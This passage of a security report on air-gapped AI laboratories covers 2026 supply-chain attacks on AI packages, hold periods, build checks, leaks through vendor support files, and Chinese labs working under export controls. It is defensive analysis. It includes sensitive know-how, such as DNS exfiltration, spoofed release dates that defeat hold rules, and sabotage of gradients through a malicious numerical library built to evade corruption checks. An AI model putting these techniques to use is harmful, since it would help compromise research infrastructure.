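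On 22 April, someone published three malicious versions of xinference, which runs AI models on an organisation's own servers. OSV's *Malicious code in xinference (PyPI)* (2026) traces the attack to a proposed code change that stole secrets from the project's build system. The code was signed "hacked by teampcp", the name of the group behind the March attacks. Satou (2026) reported in *TeamPCP strikes again* that the group denied responsibility and blamed a copycat.

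TeamPCP did claim another attack that day, on the official container images of KICS, a security scanner from Checkmarx. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) describes how automatic update software then brought a malicious KICS image into the build system of Bitwarden, a password manager. That evening, a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line program appeared.

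Researchers use PyTorch Lightning to organise their training code, so it is closer to a frontier laboratory's work than LiteLLM is. On 30 April, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI 13 minutes apart, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026). They searched for developers' credentials and used them to publish altered copies of other projects. The package normally gets 311,000 downloads a day, according to Hopper (2026). The maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces, still gave no cause on 12 May.

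LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October, although it had rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company now signed its images and normally allowed publishing only from an account tied to one office laptop. That week it had temporarily relaxed the publishing rule so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. The attackers used one engineer's account to change the release process, another's to approve the release and a third's to delete the records. LiteLLM believes they found the login tokens in the logs of an internal server that anyone on the internet could reach.

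### The same attacks inside an air gap

If a laboratory had imported any of these packages before the warnings came out, the malicious code would have found plenty of credentials on the high side but failed to send them to a server on the internet. The xinference code would have achieved nothing, because it sent what it found only once and left nothing behind on the machine, according to *A Poisoned Xinference Package Targets AI Inference Servers* (2026), from the security company Mend.io.

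A firewall is less dependable than an air gap. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a component that PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) required. For about five days, people who installed those builds on Linux with Python's usual installer got the attacker's package. It sent out SSH keys and other files hidden in DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. Many firewalled networks allow these queries, but they can't leave an air-gapped network.

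Malware can still use stolen credentials inside an air-gapped network. The malware in Lightning spread through public sites, but an attacker could write a version that spreads from one team's software to another's through a laboratory's internal code server, without an internet connection.

The malicious LiteLLM release of March could also have done harm by accident, because a bug made it keep starting new processes until the machine crashed (Trend Micro, 2026). On a training cluster, that could have stopped the whole job. An attacker who intended damage could also have deleted the checkpoints, and the laboratory would have lost all work since its last separate backup.

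Other malicious code can wait for a connection. On developers' own computers, the malicious Trivy installed a program that kept checking for further instructions. The October version of LiteLLM checked every hour, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). These checks would fail behind an air gap, but one might succeed months later if an engineer opened a temporary remote connection to repair a fault. A laboratory that discovers such code should rebuild the affected machines even if no data has leaked.

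Stuxnet is the best-known case of sabotage across an air gap. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB drives that contractors' staff carried in. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges before researchers identified it in 2010. Its instructions were built in, so it could do this damage without any outside connection.

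Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Someone planning to sabotage an AI laboratory would have an easier start, because many laboratories use PyTorch on chips that anyone can rent. A malicious numerical library could add small errors to the gradients that would look like silent data corruption. ByteDance's method of tracing such corruption compares machines with one another, so it would find nothing if every machine ran the same malicious library. Engineers would have a better chance of finding the errors if they compared the old and new versions of the library on the same input, but they would still miss code that acted only when thousands of GPUs were working together.

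### How long a laboratory would have had to wait

A hold period gives other people time to find malicious code before the laboratory accepts a release. Two older attacks show how long detection can take.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, then released version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor on 24 February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on 29 March after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. Russian intelligence officers inserted malicious code into an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. The update reached customers on 26 March 2020, and the security company FireEye revealed the attack on 13 December.

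| Malicious release | Date | Time until removal or public warning | Stopped by a 7-day hold? | 30-day hold? | 90-day hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| telnyx | 27 March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KICS images | 22 April 2026 | 1 hour 24 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
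| xinference | 22 April 2026 | Less than 18 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch Lightning | 30 April 2026 | 18 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch nightly dependency | December 2022 | About 5 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | 24 February 2024 | 34 days | No | No | Yes |
| SolarWinds update | 26 March 2020 | 262 days | No | No | No |

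A seven-day hold would have stopped every 2026 attack in the table. Extending the hold to 30 days would have stopped no more of the attacks listed. A 30-day hold on XZ Utils would have ended four days before Freund's warning.

The waiting period has to start when staff first see a particular file. When the attackers altered old versions of the Trivy add-on, they copied the original dates and authors' names, so a rule that accepted any version more than seven days old would have let the altered versions through. Staff can avoid this if they identify each file by its checksum and treat a changed file as new.

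Laboratories also need to check for warnings again just before the transfer, because PyPI can remove a malicious file from its own site but not from a laboratory's mirror. A laboratory that downloaded its packages at one random moment each month would have had about a 1-in-280 chance of picking up the malicious March version of LiteLLM. A low-side mirror that copied every new release hourly would certainly have picked it up.

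A hold on new releases works only if someone else examines them in the meantime. Users discovered the malicious March version of LiteLLM because a bug in it crashed their machines, and without that bug it might have gone unnoticed for longer. Security companies that scan new packages noticed the later Lightning release after 18 minutes and the October version of LiteLLM within six.

But the table includes only attacks that someone found. A state that wanted to sabotage one laboratory could write code that did nothing on ordinary computers, and outside users might never notice it. A hold therefore protects much better against thieves who attack everyone at once than against the operations an SL5 laboratory has to withstand.

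### The cost of waiting

Reviewers could download a release at once and review it during the hold, rather than waiting for the hold to end. The table compares the two approaches for the monthly schedule described earlier, with its 14-day review. The last column assumes staff can transfer each package as soon as both the review and the hold are over.

| Hold period | Average delay if the review follows the hold | Average delay if the review runs during the hold |
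|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | 29 days |
| 7 days | 36 days | 29 days |
| 30 days | 59 days | 33 days |
| 90 days | 119 days | 90 days |

On this schedule, a seven-day hold adds no delay if the review overlaps with it, because no package would have arrived in less than 14 days anyway. A 90-day hold adds a long delay whether or not the review overlaps with it. At the earlier example's rate of two security fixes a day, the laboratory would have at least 180 publicly known flaws unpatched at any time, instead of 58.

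A laboratory can hold new releases of different packages for different lengths of time. It could wait 90 days for a compression tool that rarely changes and seven for PyTorch. The 90-day wait would have stopped the XZ Utils attack without delaying research.

Security fixes need a faster route than other updates. PyPI gives a three-day hold on new releases as an example, and recommends pairing it with a scan for known flaws so that urgent fixes can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update software automatically, already exempt security fixes by default. Attackers could exploit this by describing a malicious release as a security fix.

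Before using the fast route, staff should therefore confirm that an independent source, such as the CVE list, describes the flaw. They should also read the changes, or copy only the fix into the version they already have. If the fast route takes two days, it also works as a short hold. In all seven 2026 cases in the table, a warning or removal came within one day.

### When the scanner is the way in

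LiteLLM's developers ran the security scanner Trivy to make their releases safer, but attackers used a malicious version of it to steal the credentials they needed to poison those releases. A month later, attackers used another scanner, KICS, against Bitwarden in the same way. Scanners are attractive targets because they read a lot of sensitive material, run automatically and need frequent updates to recognise new flaws. The malicious Trivy also ran the real scan, so its users saw the results they expected.

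An isolated laboratory would be most exposed on the low side, where staff download and check each import. If a malicious scanner ran on the same machine that held the signing key for the list of approved files, it could send the key out over that machine's internet connection.

The laboratory can prevent this by splitting the work across three machines. The first downloads files and holds no keys. The second runs the scanner without internet access, and a reviewer signs the approved list on the third. A malicious scanner could still give a wrong result, but it could not steal the signing key or approve a file. A second scanner from a different company might catch the error. After March, LiteLLM began a similar change, moving its tests, security scans and publishing into separate environments.

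The laboratory should also update the scanner program separately from its list of known vulnerabilities. The list needs to be current, but the laboratory can hold new versions of the program before installing them, as with any other software. Aqua says its commercial products avoided the malicious version of Trivy because they use an older copy, which its staff update only after a security review.

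Scan results need protection too. The malicious KICS images sent out their scan results, which often contain passwords and details of an organisation's network.

### Signatures, source code and inventories

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild a package from its published source and check whether the result matches the official download. The table shows which attacks this check and two other defences would each have stopped.

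| Attack | Require a valid signature | Build from source | Compare with an independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | Yes, if LiteLLM had signed its releases | Yes | Yes |
| xinference | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| PyTorch Lightning | Probably, if the project had signed its releases | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | No | Yes | Yes |
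| PyTorch nightly dependency | Yes, if PyTorch had signed the component | Yes, if it included the component | Yes |
| XZ Utils | No | Only from the public repository | Only from the public repository |
| SolarWinds | No | Not possible for customers | Yes, but only SolarWinds could do it |

Signatures help when an attacker bypasses the normal release process, as in the first LiteLLM attack, but not when the attacker controls that process. SolarWinds signed its malicious update, and Stuxnet carried signatures made with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The October version of LiteLLM was also signed, but its build record listed the source as "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". Staff who compared the exact name would have caught it. A laboratory that required such records for every package would have to reject PyPI's copy of PyTorch 2.15, which has none.

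Building from source has the best record against the 2026 attacks. Trivy's source code was clean, as was LiteLLM's both times, and the malicious Lightning versions had no matching release on GitHub. Building from source would not have stopped the xinference attack, because the attacker put the malicious code into the project's own repository, according to OX Security (2026), but a seven-day hold would have.

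It also matters which source a laboratory uses. In XZ Utils, the code that activated the backdoor was in the official release archive but not in the public repository, so people who built from the archive got the backdoor. A laboratory would also have to compile a package's dependencies, since a clean copy of PyTorch gives little protection if it loads a malicious component.

A software bill of materials would not have stopped any of these attacks. LiteLLM's would normally have left out Trivy, which scanned the product but was not part of it. Inventories help after a warning, when a laboratory with complete ones could find every affected machine in minutes. LiteLLM warned that other packages, including tools for building AI agents, could install it without the user asking, so a laboratory might not otherwise know which machines had it.

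None of these checks would show a laboratory whether NVIDIA's closed libraries had been tampered with, so it has to trust NVIDIA's build process, as SolarWinds' customers had to trust SolarWinds. Engineers could look for sabotage by running the same calculations with an open-source library and comparing the results, but a careful attacker could keep the errors within the normal rounding differences between the two libraries.

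## Crash dumps, support tickets and remote engineers: how information leaves through vendor support

An air gap stops malicious code from sending files out, but staff send information out themselves when they ask a vendor for help with a fault. They may attach a log to a support ticket, send a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory when it failed) or describe the machine to the vendor's engineer. Three incidents since 2023 involved these routes, though only the Okta breach is a confirmed theft of support files.

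### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft used to certify login tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. With it they could make their own tokens. Microsoft had intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its email service let the hackers use it to open government and business accounts too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

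Microsoft's rules required such keys to stay on an isolated production network, where staff could not use email or browse the web. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally gave this explanation of how the key got out:

1. In April 2021, a program that used the key crashed, and the system saved a crash dump.
2. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing bug left it in.
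3. Staff moved the dump to the internet-connected corporate network to investigate the crash. A scan for passwords and keys missed it.
4. The hackers took over an engineer's account that could open the dump.

Microsoft called this the most probable explanation but no longer had the logs to prove it. On 12 March 2024 it published a correction acknowledging that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes let the key out of the isolated network, and that the hackers then reached it through an engineer's account.

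The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers got the key. The company had considered 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created. In November 2023, Microsoft told the board that it had realised its September account was wrong soon after publishing it. The company took another four months to correct the account publicly.

The case therefore doesn't prove that a crash dump leaked the key, but it does show that Microsoft's procedures in 2021 didn't prohibit staff from taking crash dumps out of the isolated network. Microsoft now prohibits this. The company's missing logs are also a reason for an isolated laboratory to copy every file it releases and keep the copies for several years, since the same hackers were in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, almost two years before anyone noticed that they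 had the key.

### Okta's support files

Okta sells login software. To investigate a customer's problem, its staff often ask for a HAR file, which records what a browser exchanged with a website. Okta (2023) acknowledges that these files can contain session tokens, which let anyone who has them use an account without its password.

Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, reports in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access to Okta's support files from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder opened files from 134 customers and used tokens in them to take over sessions at five. Bradbury traces the breach to a password that an employee had saved in a personal Google account. According to Krebs on Security (2023), Okta revealed in November that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users.

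Okta's investigators missed the downloads for 14 days because they had checked only who opened files through support cases. The intruder used a separate Files tab, which produced a different kind of log entry. Okta found the account responsible only after BeyondTrust, a security company and one of the affected customers, supplied an IP address the intruder had used.

The customers had sent these files at Okta's request. One victim, Cloudflare, traced an attack to a token in a support ticket that its employee had recently created, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Okta then advised customers to remove credentials from HAR files before sharing them, as Tech Newsday's *Okta customers’ data exposed in support system breach* (2023) reported.

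A session token from an air-gapped network would be useless to an outsider, who couldn't reach the login page, but design secrets could still be useful. Okta could revoke the stolen tokens, whereas a laboratory can't take back a training method after someone has read it. The laboratory could ask vendors to delete its files when a case closes, which would leave less for a later intruder to find.

### What the digital escorts could judge

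In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive but unclassified information at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Pentagon rules barred foreigners from handling this information, so the engineers worked through "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer sent commands during a video call, and the escort pasted them into the system.

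An escort could stop an engineer from viewing passwords or customer data, end a suspicious session and report it, but many escorts could not tell what a complicated command would do. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that escorts would have "no idea" if a script called fix_servers.sh did something malicious. One advertisement for the job offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance but not technical skills. Federal guidelines for on-site maintenance called for "technically qualified" escorts.

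Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an employee in the United States also reviewed requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped design the escort arrangement, said that audit logs and other controls left little risk. Indy Crowley, who presented the arrangement to officials, said that hiring US citizens for all the work would have made the cloud too expensive for the government.

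ProPublica did not identify any attack by an escorted engineer, but an unskilled escort might not have noticed one. Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the Pentagon in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers, according to a copy that ProPublica obtained.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025. In August, the Pentagon opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit, though it told ProPublica that escorted engineers from some other countries might still be an acceptable risk. Rules issued in September allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries", ProPublica reported. Escorts must now understand the technology they supervise, and logs must identify the escort and the engineer and record the commands.

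A defence law followed on 18 December (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). It bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the Pentagon's cloud systems. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), written just before the signing, the ban applies even to people supervised by a US citizen and covers receiving information from the systems. Stefanik (2025), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, had proposed a ban on receiving technical details such as system configurations, performance metrics and access logs. A definition that broad would prevent a chip maker from showing an ordinary diagnostic file from these systems to a specialist from one of the four countries.

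The same difficulty could arise on an air-gapped system. A technician might read error messages to the vendor over the telephone and type in the commands the vendor suggests. The technician would need to know what each command does and which details of the error are secret.

### What a GPU cluster's support files contain

NVIDIA supplies a script that collects information about a faulty machine. According to Debian's Linux manual page *nvidia-bug-report.sh*, the script needs full administrator rights and produces a compressed file that the user can email to NVIDIA or post on its Linux forum. Lambda's *Using the nvidia-bug-report.log file to troubleshoot your system* lists system journals (the operating system's record of events), driver settings and information about individual devices among the file's contents.

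Support staff may want more than this file. Nscale's *Logs for troubleshooting*, written for customers of a GPU cloud, also asks for data from the server's management controller, collected with a separate tool called NVDebug. For Blackwell chips, Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* tells users to install NVIDIA's firmware tools before generating the report. An isolated laboratory should import these tools before a fault occurs.

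Diagnosing faults in training software often requires further files, such as PyTorch error messages, communication logs from NCCL and memory dumps. CUDA can save a full dump of a GPU's state, including its memory, or a lightweight one without the memory. The table lists what these files may reveal. A GPU kernel is a routine that runs on the GPU, unlike the Linux kernel.

| Information | Where it may appear | What an outsider might learn |
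|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Full crash dumps | Part of the model's weights, training data or passwords |
| Model shapes | PyTorch errors and compiler logs | The model's size and design |
| Kernel names | GPU errors and performance traces | Which special routines the laboratory has written |
| Cluster size | NCCL logs and process numbers | How much computing the laboratory has |
| Job names | Scheduler logs and system journals | Which projects are under way |
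| File paths | Python error messages | Names of staff, projects and methods |

There is no well-documented case of an AI laboratory losing a model secret through one of these files, so the last column is an inference from how the software works. Some of the inferences are easy to make. Each of Llama 3's 126 layers has three large matrices of 16,384 by 53,248 numbers. Meta published these dimensions, but if they had been secret, someone who saw them in a log could have calculated:

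3 × 16,384 × 53,248 × 126 ≈ 330 billion parameters

That is about 81 per cent of the model's 405 billion. Process numbers can reveal the size of the cluster. They usually start from zero, with one process for each GPU, so an error from process 16,383 suggests that the job uses at least 16,384 GPUs.

### What the safeguards cost

Redaction is the cheapest safeguard. Software can remove passwords, internet addresses and other items with a predictable form. It can also replace each machine's name with a consistent label, so the vendor can still see when two errors came from the same machine. But it can't recognize 53,248 as a secret number unless someone has configured it to. Microsoft used both automatic redaction and scanning, and acknowledged in its 2024 correction that its scanning tools had limitations.

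Leaving the memory out of a memory dump altogether is safer, but the vendor then can't see the stored values, one of which may have caused the crash.

A human reviewer can catch secrets that have no fixed form, but needs to know both the research and the software. Few people know both, so the laboratory may need two reviewers for a difficult file. Review also slows every exchange with the vendor. If a fault takes four rounds of questions and the vendor answers each in a day, spending two days reviewing each outgoing file extends the exchange from four days to 12.

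Cleared support staff avoid most of this delay because they can read the original logs on site, as HPE's engineers can at Livermore. They are scarce, and they still need a reviewer's approval before sending details to colleagues outside. But they know what those colleagues need, so they can probably write a shorter and more useful report than the laboratory's own staff.

A laboratory can also refuse to return failed parts, but it then loses the manufacturer's analysis of the fault and perhaps a free replacement under warranty. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 325 a year to silent faults. Replacing them at $30,000 each would cost about $9.8 million, or 0.3 per cent of the price of all the GPUs. Other kinds of failure would add to this cost, but a large laboratory could probably afford the replacements more easily than it could do without the analysis.

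### Turning a secret crash into a public bug report

An AI laboratory can often reproduce a fault on the low side, as Livermore can with compiler bugs. Suppose that a secret model is training on B200 chips with PyTorch 2.15 when the job stops because a GPU routine tried to use memory outside its permitted area. The error message names the project, the file containing a new attention method and process 12,287. It also gives the size of the array involved, 65,536 rows by 40,960 columns. Engineers could work from this message to a public report as follows:

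1. **Find the operation.** GPUs often report errors late, so the engineers rerun the job with a setting that makes the program wait for each operation to finish. The fault turns out to be in a standard PyTorch routine.
2. **Replace the data.** They fill the array with random numbers. The routine still fails, so the secret values aren't responsible.
3. **Change the size.** An array of 32,768 by 65,536 works, but adding one column makes it fail. The working array has exactly 2³¹ entries, numbered from 0 to 2,147,483,647, which is the largest value that a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The routine probably stores positions in the array as 32-bit integers, which are too small for anything larger.
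4. **Rewrite the program.** An engineer types about ten new lines on a low-side machine with the same chip and software versions. No file leaves the high side. At two bytes per entry, the array takes about 4.3 GB, so one GPU is enough.
5. **Review and send.** A reviewer reads the ten lines. The engineer then runs NVIDIA's script on the low-side machine, whose logs contain nothing from the secret project, and attaches the result if the developers need it.

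| On the high side | In the public report | What the developers may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Array of 65,536 by 40,960 | Array of 32,768 by 65,537 | A second fault that occurs only at the original size |
| New attention method | One standard routine | The effect of the operations around it |
| Process 12,287 | A single GPU | Evidence that the fault affects many GPUs |
| Project name and file paths | Left out | Nothing useful |
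| A stopped training run | Not mentioned | A reason to treat the fault as urgent |

This case is easy because the fault depends only on the number of entries. In other cases, a reproduction without the secret can recreate only part of the problem. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to recreate the 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service, it could not forge a token without the stolen key. It did imitate how the hackers then extracted email, and later evidence from their tools confirmed that the imitation was accurate.

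If a fault disappears when engineers remove the secret attention method, they have to reveal more to the vendor, ask a cleared engineer for help or fix the fault themselves. Even the harmless report above reveals that someone with a B200 uses arrays of more than two billion entries. A series of such reports from one account could reveal much more, so the reviewer should read the laboratory's earlier reports before approving a new one.

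### The cost of not reporting faults

Microsoft and Okta both learned of their breaches from customers. The State Department had paid for extra email logs and written its own rule to detect unusual access. It alerted Microsoft on 16 June 2023, and Microsoft then found 21 more affected organisations. If the department had kept quiet to avoid discussing its email system, the hackers could have continued for longer.

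Ordinary bugs also go unfixed if the only people who encounter them don't report them. If an isolated laboratory fixes a bug in its own copy of PyTorch without reporting it, a later release may break the fix. When developers fix a reported bug, they usually add an automated test to keep it from returning, which protects the laboratory as well as other users.

A laboratory that adopts every PyTorch release has to check each private repair six or seven times a year, so ten repairs would require about 65 checks a year. Taking a day or two to prepare a public report can save work later, especially when the fault is in a standard routine and the report reveals little. If the fault occurs only with a secret method, the laboratory may have to accept the repeated checks.

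## Chinese AI laboratories working with restricted vendor support

An isolated laboratory limits its own contact with chip makers to protect its secrets. Chinese laboratories have lost some of the same support because US export controls restrict which chips they can buy and the help that comes with them. They still have the internet and public software, and their situation differs from an air gap in other ways, but their experience is the best available test of how far skilled staff can replace a vendor.

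### What the US rules restrict

US authorities banned sales of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). NVIDIA then designed the H800 for the Chinese market, and the US government restricted it in 2023. But NVIDIA regained permission to sell the H20, a weaker chip, in July 2025, and the Trump administration approved sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), exporters must certify that H200s will not serve military users and may not let such users access the chips remotely.

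| What a laboratory needs | Position under US rules |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Depends on the model: H100 banned, H200 allowed on conditions |
| Repairs and replacement parts | NVIDIA can't legally provide them in China for restricted products |
| Private technical advice | Restricted for military users and for unpublished chip-making technology; NVIDIA advised a civilian laboratory in 2024 |
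| Published code and research | Generally outside the rules |

A Chinese engineer can download a new version of PyTorch the day it comes out, read the papers behind it and discuss a bug with its developers.

### Repairing NVIDIA chips without NVIDIA

Outside China, NVIDIA usually replaces GPUs that fail within the warranty period, normally three years. In China, around a dozen small companies repair restricted GPUs. Two of them, both in Shenzhen, described the business anonymously to BNN Bloomberg.

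One repair company had worked on gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 its owners had set up a separate company that could repair up to 500 AI chips a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each. It tests repairs in a room that holds 256 servers and is set up to simulate a customer's data centre. A second repair company fixes up to 200 chips a month and charges about 10 per cent of a GPU's original price. Technicians at both companies replace fans and other broken parts, and diagnose and repair circuit boards and GPU memory.

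Industry sources said that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, a company that does 500 repairs a month could maintain 12,000 to 30,000 GPUs. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, so one such company might be able to support a cluster of that size.

NVIDIA called the use of restricted products without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair prices are evidence against the economic claim. The technical claim is harder to judge because the repair companies gave no figures for how many repairs fail or how long a repaired GPU lasts. They also can't fix bugs in firmware that NVIDIA has to sign.

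An air-gapped laboratory could set up a similar workshop on its own site to repair boards that its security staff won't release. The first company went from repairing gaming cards to repairing hundreds of AI chips a month in less than a year, so experienced technicians can evidently learn the work quickly.

### NVIDIA's help for DeepSeek

NVIDIA's engineers still helped at least one Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek, after the H800 came under export controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained company records from 2024 about DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that NVIDIA staff had helped DeepSeek make training much more efficient.

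He quoted two passages from the records, one crediting an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and the other noting that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's public report on V3 contains the same phrase and figure, so the quotations don't show which improvements came from NVIDIA. The letter is better evidence that the two companies worked together than of what NVIDIA contributed.

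Moolenaar described NVIDIA's help as "standard technical support" for what looked like a civilian customer, and he did not accuse the company of breaking the law. DeepSeek was on no US blacklist. He complained that China's military later used DeepSeek's models, which NVIDIA had not foreseen. He wanted strict enforcement of the H200 rule even if that ended H200 sales to China altogether. NVIDIA replied that China's military had plenty of domestic chips and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. As quoted by The Standard, NVIDIA did not address the technical help.

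If the committee's account is right, Nvidia helped the engineers who built DeepSeek-V3, a model often cited as proof that good engineers can overcome restrictions on hardware.

### Low-level engineering on restricted chips

The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. To compensate, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for managing communication while they trained V3. They wrote some of the communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for NVIDIA's chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

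DeepSeek took this approach further in V4, released as a preview in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of one) to only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to one another and return the results.

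DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how to hide that travel time. The software divides the experts into small groups and moves data for one group while another is calculating. The chips never have to wait for data if:

C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

Here C is the chip's calculating speed and B is the bandwidth of its connection. V_comp is the number of operations each token needs from an expert, and V_comm is the number of bytes that must be sent. If h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token and d is the expert's internal width, V4-Pro needs 6hd operations and 3h bytes. V_comp/V_comm is therefore 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second needs a connection of about 163 GB/s, and a faster one would not speed up this part of the model. Good software can therefore remove much of the disadvantage of a chip with slow connections.

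The method ran ordinary serving workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as software that doesn't combine the steps this way. DeepSeek tested the method on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips and published the NVIDIA version.

DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own open library, DeepGEMM, for all matrix multiplication. Its engineers wanted a token to give exactly the same result wherever it appeared in a batch, which cuBLAS could not guarantee. They wrote routines for most other operations in TileLang, an open-source programming language, and worked closely with its developers.

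An isolated laboratory with equally good programmers could do much of this. But DeepSeek still relied on NVIDIA's driver and firmware, and its work on TileLang benefited from regular contact with people outside the company.

### The failed attempt to train on Ascend

Huawei sells the Ascend series of AI chips, the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's. Its software platform, CANN, serves the same purpose as CUDA and includes a library of routines, a compiler and HCCL, the counterpart of NVIDIA's NCCL. An add-on called torch_npu connects CANN to PyTorch.

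In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to switch from NVIDIA chips after it released R1 in January, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips for training and used Huawei's for serving, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025).

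Both accounts repeat the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm each other. The research firm SemiAnalysis also wrote that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still served most of DeepSeek's output. The length of the delay is uncertain. DeepSeek did not release V4 until 15 months after R1, but it published smaller updates in between and may have had other reasons to wait.

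Ascend chips could train large models at the time. In May 2025, Huawei reported training its own 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of them. But Huawei could design that model to suit its hardware, whereas DeepSeek was trying to move its existing methods to a new platform.

If the R2 report is accurate, a laboratory can fail even with the vendor's engineers on site. At Livermore, HPE and AMD engineers spent years preparing the software for El Capitan before the machine arrived. An isolated laboratory that buys an unfamiliar accelerator would need similar preparation time, however many vetted engineers its supplier provides.

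### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4

Public accounts conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the new model, but The Standard reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used. Before the release, an unnamed senior US official claimed that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on NVIDIA's most advanced chips.

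DeepSeek's paper gives only indirect evidence of which chips were used for training. It describes the low-level software mainly in terms of NVIDIA GPU features, and the training system builds on the one used for V3. Much of the training probably ran on NVIDIA chips, with Ascend chips contributing to V4-Flash, but the proportions are unknown.

The evidence about serving is better. Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei said its newest chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, had "day zero" support for V4. Several other Chinese chip makers were also ready on the day of release. TrendForce noted that non-NVIDIA chips had typically taken months to catch up in the past.

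Huawei had a head start because DeepSeek gave it, but not US chip makers, early access to V4. NVIDIA (2026) nevertheless lists V4-Pro as available on its platform from 23 April. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM serving software didn't work well with the model at first. SemiAnalysis staff fixed a bug in the open-source code, and NVIDIA's engineers merged the fix.

If an isolated laboratory kept its model's design secret, every chip maker would be in NVIDIA's position, unable to prepare its software for a design it had not seen. The laboratory would have to do that work itself or reveal the design to a few vetted engineers.

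### The work needed to use Ascend

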